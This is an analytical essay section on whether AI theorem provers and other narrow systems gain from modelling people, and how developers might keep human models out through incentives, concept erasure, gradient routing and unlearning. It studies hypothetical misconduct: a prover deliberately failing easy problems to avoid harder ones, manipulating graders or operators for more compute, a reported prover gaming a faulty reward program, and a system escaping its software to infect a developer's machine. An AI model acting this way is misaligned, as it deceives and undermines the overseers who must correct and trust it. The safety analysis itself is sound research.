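### What training rewards and what a planner would pursue

So far, "gain" has meant an increase in score that training could reinforce. Training adjusts the weights towards whatever earned more reward on the training problems, which requires no goals or foresight in the prover. A planning system, by contrast, has some representation of an objective and chooses actions by predicting their results. It might predict that information about people would be useful in a new situation, even if such information was never useful in training.

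Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases the reward the agent observes. In the diagram of a pure theorem prover, no path leads from the proof through a person to the reward. A mathematician may be delighted or misled by the proof, but neither reaction affects U, so the prover has no instrumental goal to influence the mathematician, even though it does influence them.

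That conclusion applies only to the setting in the diagram. If a system trained this way ended up with a general objective, such as proving as many theorems as possible, and then had access to email or a command line, describing its situation would require a new diagram with new paths. In written comments on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay, Shah argued that such hypothetical incentives exist in any situation and don't matter in practice, because they never come into play during training. Garrabrant accepted this for simple systems trained on the outputs of a program.

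Shah's answer is persuasive for a network that only repeats the kinds of behaviour that training reinforced, but less so for a capable planner, which can act on an opportunity it has never practised using. Everitt and colleagues expect instrumental goals to matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them, but they leave open whether that capability requires advanced causal reasoning or whether cruder methods might be enough.

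### Human graders

Changing how a prover is scored or run can give it further reasons to model people. The simplest change is to let people judge its proofs.

Suppose every theorem has a short proof and a detailed one, both valid, and half of all graders give credit only to short proofs while the other half give credit only to detailed ones. A prover with no information about its grader gets credit half the time, while one that has information about the grader's preference always gets it. More search does not shrink this gain of 50 percentage points, because the grader's preference now affects the reward directly and cannot be inferred from the theorem.

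A human grader also gives the prover an incentive to change the grader's mind. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. A diagram allows one if a path runs from the decision through some variable to the utility. Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward when a user clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by making the user more emotional and easier to predict. With human graders, the same kind of path runs from the proof through the grader's opinion to the reward.

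For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest separately training a model of the user's original preferences and rewarding the recommender for the clicks that model predicts. The recommender then gets no reward for changing the user's opinions. Developers could similarly reward a prover using a fixed model of what graders like, which would remove the incentive to influence graders. But this would not help them keep human models out of the prover, because the reward would still depend on a model of people's tastes, and information about those tastes would be as valuable as before.

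The incentive to model people also depends on what a person contributes to the reward. Shah asked Garrabrant whether an AI learning from a program how to break problems into parts would acquire an incentive to manipulate a person who took over from the program and gave identical feedback. Garrabrant agreed that nothing would change unless the AI knew or could work out that it was dealing with a person. A theorem prover therefore gains nothing from modelling someone who only runs Lean and passes on the verdict, but it does gain from modelling someone who prefers one valid proof to another.

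Strictly speaking, a theorem prover graded by humans is no longer a pure theorem prover. But developers' tastes can affect even a pure one if the developers choose between versions of it.

### Computing power and the people who control it

More computing power usually helps a prover. In the problem-setter example, each extra attempt raises its success rate by ten percentage points until it can try all ten strategies. If nothing the prover does can change its computing budget, this benefit gives it no reason to model people.

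A prover can gain from modelling people if its behaviour affects its budget. Suppose an operator reads a progress report on each problem and grants one more attempt if the report looks promising. A prover that can try three strategies and doesn't know the setter can raise its success rate from 30% to 40% by always getting the extra attempt. Information about what the operator finds promising can therefore add up to ten percentage points. If a scheduling program allots the attempts instead, the prover gains from information about the program. Information about people then helps only to the extent that it predicts how they wrote or configured the program.

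An organisation running a prover on hard open problems would have good reason to give more computing power to the attempts that seem closest to success, and a person or program would have to judge which those are.

This is a more specific version of Hubinger's worry that a system built only to solve scientific problems might seek resources. Whether that gives it a reason to model people depends on whether people control access to those resources, as they do for most computing equipment.

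### Effects that last beyond one problem

Provers usually train in episodes, each of which is one attempt to prove one statement. If the reward for an episode depends only on that attempt, the prover gets no reward for affecting later attempts. An attempt can still affect later ones, because a new lemma may enter a library that they use, or developers may use the results to decide what the prover trains on next.

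If developers trained the prover on its total reward over many episodes, it could gain from influencing which problems they give it later. Suppose it can solve 90% of an easy set of problems and 20% of a hard set, and its developers move it permanently to the hard set once its success rate goes above 80%. By deliberately failing some easy problems, the prover could stay at 80% indefinitely and earn far more reward in the long run than it would on the hard set. To do this reliably, it would need to know how its developers decide when to move it.

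With separate rewards for each episode, that path does not affect the score. It is less clear what happens when a system trains repeatedly on data its earlier versions helped produce. Garrabrant discussed this for iterated amplification, a proposal in which a person answers difficult questions with an AI's help and a new AI is trained to match the answers. He thought that searching directly for an AI that agreed with the person it was helping would create an incentive to manipulate that person. The actual training only moves the new AI towards existing answers, which creates much weaker pressure to manipulate, although many rounds might restore some of it. He said he was confused about how to think about the difference.

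NanoProof and AlphaProof also learn from their own earlier proofs, but a program checks those proofs before they are used for training. Any pressure that builds up over the rounds would therefore relate mainly to Lean and the search procedure. This would change if a company kept training a prover on its users' requests and reactions. Everitt and colleagues' analysis of reward tampering mainly covers systems that learn while in use, in the same environment that computes their rewards. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems trained on data collected beforehand, but leave the details for later work.

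### From no gain to no human model

Even if developers avoid all of these arrangements and information about people brings the prover no gain, the prover may still contain such information.

Everitt and colleagues show why with a system that predicts university applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their imaginary population, race affects which school a student attends, the quality of the school affects later grades, and gender has no effect on grades. Telling the system an applicant's race would not improve its predictions, because race affects grades only through the school, which the system already observes. Race therefore has no value of information. The best predictions still depend on race, because a change of race could change the school and therefore the prediction. They call this dependence a response incentive.

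If the designers hide the high school, the result reverses. Predictions no longer respond to race, but knowing an applicant's race would now help.

The same two results apply to provers. An unlimited prover gains nothing from knowing the setter, but its proofs still vary with the setter's habits, which determine the statements it receives. A limited prover, like the system that cannot see the high school, misses some of what the statement implies, so separate information about the setter becomes useful.

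Information about people can also remain in a network as a by-product. A feature that detects a certain style of statement may help the prover choose tactics and also happen to reveal who wrote the statement. Training creates no pressure to remove this connection if it does not increase the loss.

Conversely, a prover might benefit greatly from information about people but never acquire it, because its data contain no clues or because training never leads it to use them. For example, a prover trained on machine-generated theorems and then used on human competition problems might do better with information about the kinds of problems competition setters like, but nothing in its training would have provided that information.

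### Whether mathematics could reveal the physical world

To influence an operator deliberately, a prover would first need to work out that the operator exists. Whether it could do so from mathematics alone came up on LessWrong, an online forum where many people write about AI alignment. In October 2024, a user called TsviBT posted an overview of methods for greatly increasing human intelligence, and some commenters discussed a superhuman proof assistant.

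Those who thought a pure theorem prover could be safe argued that a system that only thinks about mathematics need not even know that the real world exists, because nobody can deduce its existence from first principles. One commenter, Logan, suggested training the system on no outside data at all and doubted that it would derive the physical world from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms of arithmetic. Another commenter agreed and thought an AI specialising in human biology could discover enough to escape or to manipulate a hidden operator, but that clean mathematical data would not give even a superhumanly intelligent system enough clues. Some vastly more powerful agent might manage it, but a slightly superhuman proof assistant would not need to be nearly that powerful.

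A critic replied that a system could break out of its software, take over the hardware and infect a developer's machine without knowing anything about the developer's life. Nobody knows how to keep a computer secure against humans, the critic argued, let alone against something superhuman running on the computer itself. The critic also doubted that developers would stay away from the system, finding it implausible that they would spend $10 million on a training run and then measure only performance on proofs. The infection would happen when somebody logged in to debug the system.

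The critic also asked how a proof assistant could help to save the world. Any answer would probably require people to understand the proofs as well as learn whether they existed, which would take a much wider channel than a series of yes-or-no answers. Logan's supporter claimed only that a narrow mathematical assistant could safely be more capable at mathematics than a general AI that knew about computers and people.

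The objection about computers is stronger for some provers than for others. AlphaGeometry's network learned about points, lines and circles, not about processors or networks. A Lean prover learns to write code in a real programming language, and a real program checks that code during training. Meituan's prover learned to pass a faulty reward program without solving the problems, and without needing a theory of its developers. Logan's supporter thought that a system could safely learn programming as well as mathematics if developers first removed details such as variable names, which might give clues about the physical world. Renaming variables would hide some facts about programmers, but the system would still learn a lot about how software works.

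One commenter also pointed out that a system that only wants to solve problems still needs computing power. Another replied that people will build up computing power anyway, because ordinary uses of AI already need so much. But even if the total supply grows, a system could gain from having a larger share of it. The better answer is that a pure prover has no evidence of a computer it could acquire, but this answer works only if it never gets such evidence.

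None of this rules out accidental harm. A system can also come to depend on a physical side effect without representing it, as the circuits that evolved into radios did.

### Shah and Garrabrant on incentives

Shah does not think a useful system can have no incentive at all to model people. In the 2021 conversation he said there will always be one if we define "incentive" broadly enough, because a system needs some information about what people prefer to do something they like. He gave a smaller example in his written comments, where he said that a system could probably learn something useful from the fact that humans decided to build it.

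A problem that a person has posed in a competition probably has a solution of reasonable length. A prover could use this to better decide how long to search and whether to look for a proof or a disproof. Randomly generated statements wouldn't provide this information.

Shah therefore prefers to ask how strong the incentive is. His spectrum runs from systems that train on purely automatic examples to systems for sales and marketing. Because he thinks the task matters most, he expects an AI that designs better transistors to learn mainly about transistors, even if a person is involved in its training, though it may also learn how people think about transistors. He guessed that for physics, feedback on a system's reasoning might multiply the amount of information about people by ten, though he admitted he made that number up. For sales or marketing, it might add 1%, because the task already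 requires so much information about people.

Garrabrant was willing to grant much of this, because he cared about whether a system models people at all. In the written exchange he also distinguished an incentive to manipulate people from an incentive to learn how to. Training a system to predict a person across a wide range of situations might give it no reason to manipulate that person, but it would still teach many of the necessary skills. Shah agreed that prediction and manipulation share many skills. How much a system learns about manipulation depends partly on how broad its predictions are. The prover in the problem-setter example only has to predict which of a few strategies a problem needs, which teaches it almost nothing useful for deceiving anyone. A prover that had to satisfy human graders on every aspect of its proofs would learn more.

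The two men came closest to agreement on how far the safety case extends. Shah said the reason for optimism about an AI confined to science is that it has no knowledge of humans, so it could not carry out a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it can act against people successfully. He mostly accepted this for systems somewhat smarter than humans, but in the limit of very great intelligence he was much more afraid of a science-only AI than of one that had learned from people throughout its training. If the science-only AI had goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. A sufficiently capable system could learn about them very quickly and then act.

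A system that learned from people would also have the relevant knowledge, but Shah hoped its training would have made it try to help them. A system that started with no human models would have no comparable protection once it gained that knowledge.

Garrabrant agreed that the approach postpones the problem. He said he definitely did not want people to rely on such systems forever, since human values have to shape the future at some point. He was also unsure whether modelling humans or avoiding it carried more risk. An AI that has to discover how to reason without people to learn from may do so in alien ways that are difficult to understand. He regarded this as a different kind of risk from that of human modelling, and wanted researchers to explore both approaches because neither satisfied him.

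Gurkenglas, a participant in the question session, suggested that an AI with no incentive to model people might still attack whoever is running its simulation. If it reasoned about agents in general, it would need to infer only that some agent was there, without knowing that the agent was human. Garrabrant replied that thinking about agents in general is already frightening, though less so than thinking about people. A prover could encounter agents through theorems in game theory, or perhaps through having to decide how to use its own limited search time. Garrabrant did not know how much of this kind of thinking every very powerful system would need, but said that if some of it is unavoidable, a lot of plans are probably doomed.

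## Limiting what the world model represents

If a content boundary keeps every representation of people out of a prover, the prover can't use information about them, even if that information would raise its score. The hard parts are deciding what counts as a representation of a person and keeping such representations out.

### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" is an AI that is allowed to model minds only in as much detail as a permitted list allows. It could still be extremely good at understanding material objects and technology, which, according to Arbital, might be enough for some achievements that change the world's prospects. Besides limiting how the AI models people, the restriction would also prevent it from modelling alien civilisations and distant superintelligences, and from doing some of its reasoning about itself.

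Yudkowsky sketched two routes to such a system. One is a cleanly designed AI, possibly able to modify itself, that detects when a modelling problem is about to involve modelling a mind and switches to a permitted model. It would need to reliably recognise every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that people only partly affect, such as road traffic. It might also need a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies a computation as definitely not a person. The test would have to cover every hypothesis the AI could consider, resist loopholes, and still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to work. These restrictions would also have to survive any changes the AI made to its own code.

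The other route is an AI that cannot improve itself and runs on an algorithm its designers know, with carefully limited capabilities. AlphaGeometry fits this description fairly well, since its formal language cannot describe people. The main remaining task would be stopping the system from creating human models elsewhere, such as in a second AI that it builds. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the system modelled it, and never approve the manipulation of programmers. Yudkowsky warned that this would take constant vigilance, especially if the system tried to start modelling a new human-related subject every second and somebody had to check each one by hand.

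He acknowledged that an AI that cannot model minds in detail cannot use several obvious ways of working out what people value, even when it only has to carry out a limited command. Most of the other problems of building an AI that follows orders and accepts correction would remain, though he thought it plausible that the restriction would make them significantly easier.

A commenter on the Arbital article doubts that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety unless the world had become extremely well coordinated. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine developers who can control an AI only until it starts thinking about people. If such thinking were enough to cause trouble, it would suggest a deeper fault that would probably cause harm in some other way.

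### Why draw the line at people

Garrabrant argues for this boundary because he doubts that overseers could tell legitimate modelling of people from manipulation. A system that explains something clearly and a system that misleads its reader both have to predict what the reader will believe, so their internal workings may look much the same. He thought it was more feasible to tell either system from one that reasons about physics, though he thought this might take 20 years of serious effort.

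He pointed out that developers need only a boundary that excludes the bad behaviour and includes enough good behaviour to be useful, even if it excludes some good behaviour too. He suggested letting a system think about better transistors, scanning technology or quantum computers, but never letting it start thinking about humans or agency. This would also exclude much harmless reasoning about people, a loss he accepted.

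Another participant in the same exchange suggested why this could make deception easier to notice. A system that deals with people can move from honest communication to manipulation in small steps. But for a system that works only on mathematics, tricking the judge is very different from any other strategy that succeeds. An overseer would therefore have good reason for alarm on finding a detailed model of the judge inside a prover, but less reason on finding a model of readers inside a writing assistant, because every competent writing assistant has one.

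This partly answers the sceptical comment on Arbital, because a boundary that reveals thinking about people is useful even if that thinking is only a symptom of a deeper fault. Shah had a different doubt, suspecting that good reasoning is messy and can't be sharply separated from what humans want. He preferred to combine many forms of oversight, including inspecting the concepts a network has learned and testing how it would have acted in other situations.

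### What counts as representing a person

A hypothetical theorem prover might have an internal feature that responds to statements written like textbook exercises, which are short, have few hypotheses, and usually have a proof that uses all of them. The feature carries information about how teachers write, but whether it represents people is debatable. There are at least three criteria for deciding.

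The weakest criterion for saying that a network represents something is that a probe can read it from the network's activity. By this criterion, if a probe separates textbook exercises from research lemmas with 95% accuracy, the network represents that distinction, although the probe may have learned part of it itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that when researchers supply the labels, the world model could be in the agent, the probe or both. Comparing the result with that from an untrained network helps separate the network's contribution from the probe's, as it did in Karvonen's chess experiment.

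A stricter criterion is that the network must use the information. Researchers can test this by switching the feature on for a statement that is not an exercise. If the prover then searches more for proofs that use every hypothesis and predicts a shorter proof, the feature affects its decisions. A useful textbook feature would probably meet this criterion too.

The strictest criterion is that the information predicts what people do in new settings. Fuller knowledge of teachers would help predict which step a student will get wrong, or which of two proofs a teacher will choose for a lecture. The textbook feature would almost certainly fail such tests. It captures that certain statements have short proofs, but not that teachers want students to finish their homework. It would work just as well if a program had written the exercises by the same rules.

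| Criterion | Does the textbook feature meet it? | Weakness as a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read it | yes | forbids almost any useful prover |
| The network uses it | probably | misses knowledge the network does not currently use |
| It predicts people in new settings | no | nobody can test every setting |

The right criterion depends on what the boundary is for. Manipulating an operator takes fairly general knowledge, so the strictest criterion is best for preventing manipulation. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about audits requires a lower threshold, because a feature that tracks only one reviewer's taste in proofs could make that reviewer's approval worthless as evidence.

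### Models that engineers write or verify

Engineers can know what a world model contains if they write it in a language they can read. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a research programme built on this idea at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Advanced AI would help human experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, consisting of its possible states and rules for how they change. The experts would also define harm in terms of that model. An AI would then search for a proof that a proposed system keeps the probability of harm below a set bound, and a formally verified proof checker would check the proof.

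Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit the model, because the proof is only as reliable as the model. They could identify which of its variables represent people. Some would, since his examples include epidemics and power grids, and he notes that a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. A model of the grid could represent that demand as a single curve, without representing why people use electricity. An auditor could easily see that this was a crude model of people and decide whether to allow it.

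The audit covers only the written model. Dalrymple's design adapts pretrained AI models to help write it, and the network that runs the grid also starts from a pretrained model. Those networks may contain a great deal of information about people. Leaving people out of the written model also weakens the guarantee, because a harm that depends on how a person reacts cannot occur in a model without people, so the proof does not rule it out.

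Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes planning in a model that is wrong on purpose. His agent learns about the real world, constructs an altered version of it, finds the action that scores best in the altered version, and then performs that action in the real one. If c is the altered world and U the agent's utility, the agent chooses

a* = argmax_a E_c[U | a]

Holtman introduces the idea with a game in which a player adds the numbers on a green die and a red die. In an altered version, the red die has a 6 on every side. A planner that used the altered version to decide whether to bet on a total of at least 7 would predict a win every time. With real dice, it would win 21 times in 36, or about 58%.

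He applies the method to safety mechanisms such as an emergency stop button and an input terminal through which people can improve the agent's reward function. The altered model suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate these mechanisms. The same method could in principle remove people from the planning model altogether.

A prover whose planning model leaves out people can still affect them. Suppose it can run its search on either of two computers. The slower one is idle and gives it a 60% chance of finding a proof. The faster one gives it a 70% chance but also schedules operations at a hospital, and the search would stop the scheduling and make patients wait. The planning model includes the speed of each computer but not the hospital or any people, so the prover chooses the faster one.

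The planner could not take the patients' reactions into account, so it gained nothing from them. In the same model, an email begging an administrator for more computing time would have no value, because the model contains nobody to read it. A planner whose world model leaves out people cannot choose an action for its effect on somebody's mind, but it also cannot reject an action because it would hurt someone.

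### Removing content from a trained network

Most neural networks have no separate world model for engineers to read or edit. To limit what such a network represents, engineers have to remove information from its weights or activations.

LEACE, a concept-erasure method that Nora Belrose and colleagues presented in 2023, edits a network's internal activity so that linear probes can no longer recover a chosen concept. If h is the activity, and z is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, LEACE makes the average activity the same in both cases, E[h | z = 1] = E[h | z = 0], while changing h as little as possible. A linear probe trained in the usual way then does no better than one that ignores the activity and always makes the same prediction.

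LEACE removes only linear information, so nonlinear information can remain. Suppose two internal values, a and b, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a statement comes from a textbook exactly when a and b are equal. The textbook cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average to (0, 0), and so do the others, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). LEACE would therefore remove nothing, but multiplying a by b would still identify the source every time. Later layers of a neural network can do this kind of computation.

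Gradient routing works during training instead. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use it to control where in a network each subject ends up. Every training example normally produces a gradient, which indicates how to adjust all the weights to reduce the error on that example. The method blocks or reweights parts of the gradient, depending on the example. To remove a subject from a language model, Cloud and colleagues followed three steps:

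1. Add extra neurons to some layers.
2. Train the model from scratch, directing updates from the unwanted subject mainly to the extra neurons.
3. Delete those neurons and briefly fine-tune the rest to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues first tested gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The subject they wanted to remove was forests, and it covered any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When the labels missed some of these stories, gradient routing removed the subject more effectively than filtering out the labelled ones. They attribute this to "absorption". Once the extra neurons contain useful features for forest stories, the unlabelled stories use those features too, so the rest of the network has less to learn from them. In a larger model, they directed only the word "California" to one internal dimension, and related words such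 as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with it.

A harder test used a model with 700 million parameters and 20 words related to virology. Deleting the chosen region initially raised the model's prediction error more on general text (by 1.94) than on text about hazardous biology (by 1.69). Cloud and colleagues then repaired the model with general text and retrained it on two biology examples. The error on biology stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for general text. Some of the removal therefore survived, though retraining on two examples is a weak test of whether the knowledge can be recovered.

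*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved the method and tested it against much stronger attacks. Its version, selective gradient masking, lets labelled unwanted examples update only a designated set of weights. For some of the remaining text, training sets those weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled examples update all the weights as usual.

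To measure leakage, they tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, 144 million tokens of the Spanish text was unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They then removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and measured how much fine-tuning it needed to match the performance of an unfiltered model. They compared their method with two data filters and with RMU, which corrupts a trained model's internal representations of a subject.

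| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million, so recovering the knowledge took roughly two-thirds as much biology text as the training data contained. This is good evidence that the knowledge was removed rather than suppressed, though recovery still takes little computing power for a model of this size. The method used 5–6% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues measured only prediction error, because their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous skills.

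Developers who start from a finished model face a harder task. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes REX, a method for mixture-of-experts models, which consist partly of many sub-networks called experts. REX moves unwanted knowledge into designated experts and then deletes those experts. Gradient masking alone left the model scoring 68.4% on a test of hazardous knowledge, because it keeps new material out of the original experts but doesn't remove what they already hold. Even with REX's additional steps, deleting the designated experts left 30.5–36.6 points of the biology score in the remaining weights, which required a separate cleanup.

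Another approach tries to slow relearning. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) identifies the internal gates whose changes would help most if somebody retrained the model on a forbidden subject. If h is the input to a gate with weights w, then u = w·h, and the gradient through the gate is c·φ′(u)·h, where φ is a standard activation function and c depends on the rest of the network. The method pushes u far below zero, where φ is almost flat. At u = −10, φ′ is about 1,200 times smaller than at u = 0, so fine-tuning barely changes the gate. This obstacle is local, and an attacker could still try to retrain the model through gates that the method did not seal.

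Knowledge of people would be much harder to isolate than Spanish or biology, for the same reason it would be harder to filter out. Isolating it would mean routing almost all ordinary text, and Cloud and colleagues found that routing more data did more damage to other abilities. They also note that abilities can depend on one another, so removing one may necessarily harm others. In a language model, following a conversation and predicting the person in it may be largely the same ability.

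### Stand-ins and rebuilt models

A boundary that removes every variable labelled as a person can leave other variables that carry information about people. Suppose engineers delete the record of which of two equally likely graders marked each proof but keep the time of day. If one grader does 90% of the marking in the morning and the other does 90% in the afternoon, knowing whether it is morning or afternoon provides about 0.53 bits of information about the grader. A prover could learn to write detailed proofs in the morning and short ones in the afternoon. In Everitt and colleagues' example of university applicants, the school was similarly a proxy for race.

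An auditor has a fair chance of spotting such a stand-in in a written model, because someone has to include the time of day and connect it to the score. But in a neural network, the stand-in may be a combination of thousands of values, none of which means anything alone. The boundary also can't forbid every variable that correlates with people, because electricity demand, road traffic and the difficulty of competition problems all do.

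A system can also rebuild what engineers have removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models remained vulnerable to anyone who supplied the missing facts in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models treated with their method. Deleting weights removes stored knowledge but leaves the general ability to learn from new information, which is much of what makes a capable system useful. To keep the content out permanently, engineers would have to monitor the system's working memory for as long as it ran. They would also have to apply the same limits to any other program the system wrote, which is why Yudkowsky connected this problem with preventing the creation of further AIs.

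### Testing for knowledge the examiner already has

Checking the boundary is a separate problem. A reply to Christiano's 2021 post on hiding information from an AI describes it as a game in which an adversary tries to extract some fact X from a model's internal states, and training adjusts the model until the adversary fails. The game works only if the adversary does not already know X.

An examiner with no access to the prover's internal activity will be right half the time when guessing which of two equally likely graders marked a proof. If access raises its accuracy to 80%, the extra 30 percentage points must have come from the prover. But if the question is whether long proofs tire people out, an examiner that already knows they do will answer correctly with or without access. The difference in accuracy will be zero even if the prover represents that fact perfectly.

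Mutual information doesn't avoid the problem, because it is defined only when X could have turned out differently. To apply it to human nature, according to the reply, developers would have to repeat training in many worlds with different kinds of humans. They could instead start with an ignorant examiner and train it to answer questions about people using the prover's activity, but the examiner might learn the answers from its own training. Limiting the examiner's time or computing power would make this less likely, but the examiner could then miss knowledge that the prover holds in a form too complicated for it to read.

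It is easier to test whether a model represents facts that differ from person to person. Karvonen could check his chess probe on unseen games because the players had different ratings. But this kind of test misses traits that most people share, such as what they overlook or when they stop checking, and those are probably more useful for manipulation.

Relearning speed is an indirect check on whether a network still has knowledge of people. If it learns to predict people faster than a similar network that never had that knowledge, some of the knowledge probably remained. Shilov and colleagues could make this kind of comparison because they could train a model without biology articles. A comparison network with no knowledge of people would have to be trained on almost no ordinary text, so it would differ from the original in many other ways.

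### What a capable agent has to represent

Richens and colleagues ask whether an agent could pursue a wide range of goals without any world model. They prove that, under certain conditions, it could not. Their theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, and its rules do not change over time
- the agent can observe the whole state and has at least two possible actions
- every state can eventually lead to every other
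- the agent follows a fixed, non-random policy that depends on the goal it receives
- for every goal of up to n successive steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state. The theorem says that anyone who can query the policy can compute an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

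The proof gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We tell the agent to turn left first if it will aim for the door to open at most k times in the next 100 presses, or right first if it will aim for more than k. An ideal agent chooses the more likely outcome. If it switches from right to left as k rises past about 30, the door must open about 30% of the time. The policy therefore contains that probability, even if no part of the agent resembles a model.

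The estimate improves as the agent handles longer goals (larger n). For a transition with P = 0.5 and an optimal agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.071 when n = 101 and 0.0071 when n = 10,001. If the agent achieves half the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 101. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

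*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise their actions and to partly observed environments. It also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. For agents that randomise in a fully observed environment, the extended result requires δ to be below one half and gives a less accurate estimate.

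The theorem shows that the policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. It also does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can perform perfectly on every goal that its next action settles, even if its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. Such an agent does not need a world model, though it could still have one.

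For narrow tasks, what the world model represents depends mainly on what the environment includes. In Lean, the states are sets of open goals and the actions are tactics, so a world model of that environment would describe how tactics change goals and would contain no people. The theorem does not strictly apply to an ordinary prover, which faces an unlimited number of possible states, often cannot return to earlier ones, and always has the same goal of finishing the proof. A prover may therefore need to represent even less. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that a model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

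Suppose a laboratory robot's environment consists only of machine settings, but a technician switches one machine off in 5% of time steps. A robot that reliably pursues long series of goals must encode that 5%, at least approximately. It could treat the figure as a fault rate, which would be a very crude model of the technician. An agent with broad abilities in a world full of people would probably need a more detailed model of them.

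Now suppose the technician switches the machine off more often after an alarm, or less often after a reassuring message. To keep performing well, the robot must account for alarms and messages, and its fault rate becomes a prediction of how the technician will react. Its designers could keep that prediction out of the world model by giving up some of the robot's reliability, or by moving the machine somewhere the technician can't reach it.

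## The same tasks under each boundary, and what is lost

Keeping the technician out of the laboratory robot's world model made the robot less reliable. The same rule would barely affect a Go program, while a program that writes advertisements would lose most of its ability. How much a boundary reduces performance depends largely on how closely the task involves people. Go, theorem proving, transistor design, a city transit system and sales copy cover most of that range. The transit system is Kumar and Garrabrant's example from *Thoughts on Human Models*.

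| Task | Permitted outputs | Permitted training data | Permitted contents | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | legal moves | games against itself | board positions | it keeps learning from games with people |
| Theorem proving | proofs that a checker accepts | machine-generated theorems | formal statements and proofs | the checker has a flaw |
| Transistor design | layouts of a set size | simulated devices | materials, charges and fields | the simulator is wrong about real devices |
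| City transit | a route map and timetable | street maps and trip counts | places, vehicles and trips | passengers respond to the new routes |
| Sales copy | texts of up to 100 words | product specifications | the product's features | the task requires knowledge of buyers |

For Go, designers can state all three boundaries exactly. A player chooses among at most 361 points and a pass, so each move carries no more than about 8.5 bits. The data boundary excludes human games, which AlphaZero did not need, and the content boundary excludes everything except the board. If the program plays people and keeps learning from those games, the data boundary fails first, because people's moves carry information about the people who made them. The content boundary may then fail too if the program starts to model its opponents, but it can still output only moves.

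Theorem proving is almost as easy to define. Its boundaries are less clear when the checker is faulty, when people choose the practice theorems, and when the model has internal features that represent the person who set a problem.

An AI that designs transistors could output a file of shapes and materials, learn from simulated devices, and represent only physics. These limits would exclude patents, engineering papers and any knowledge of customers. The interface limit would be the first to fail if the simulator approved a layout that would not work in a factory. The design targets would still carry information about people, because engineers have to decide how much current leakage to accept for a given gain in speed, and a phone maker would choose differently from a supercomputer maker.

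For the transit system, the boundaries can still be stated, but they start to exclude things the task needs. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a transit system is for people to use, so it is hard even to specify the task without modelling them. Even trip counts are crude data about people. A planner that represents trips but not the reasons for them can serve today's passengers, but it can't predict who will give up driving when a new line opens. The interface boundary fails differently, because a map that meets every formal requirement may still put the only station on the wrong side of a motorway.

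A 100-word limit on sales copy does little to prevent persuasion, because persuasive text fits easily within it. If developers restricted the training data and the world model to facts about the product, the system could list those facts accurately but would lack information about which of them matter to a buyer.

### Whether a program could recognise success

In the question session after the 2021 conversation, Donald Hobson remarked that anything self-play methods can do in practice would be easy by brute force with unlimited computing power. His example was AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. He was describing methods, but his remark suggests a test for whether a task is free of people. A task passes if someone can define a finite set of candidates, C, and a program, V, that recognises success without a model of people. A computer could then solve the task by trying every candidate.

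Go passes because the board has at most 3³⁶¹ arrangements of stones, or about 10¹⁷², and the rules determine the winner. Proving a given theorem also passes if we limit the length of the proof. With 64 symbols and a limit of 10,000 characters, there are 2⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and V is the proof checker. Deciding which theorems are worth proving does not pass, because a program would need some account of what interests mathematicians.

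Transistor design passes once engineers have written down their targets and trust their simulator. The transit system passes only in part, because search can't determine how much weight to give each group's time. Suppose a city has 15 possible lines and can afford four. An ordinary computer could score all 1,365 combinations by the minutes they save. One network saves 10,000 commuters six minutes a day each, or 60,000 minutes. Another saves 1,000 people without cars 45 minutes each, or 45,000. The commuters' network scores higher, but if the city counts each minute twice for people without cars, the other network wins with 90,000.

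Sales copy fails the test because success means somebody buys the product. Developers could train a model to predict purchases and search for the text with the highest predicted sales, but V would then contain a model of human buyers. The search would select whatever words most raised predicted sales, whether they informed buyers or misled them.

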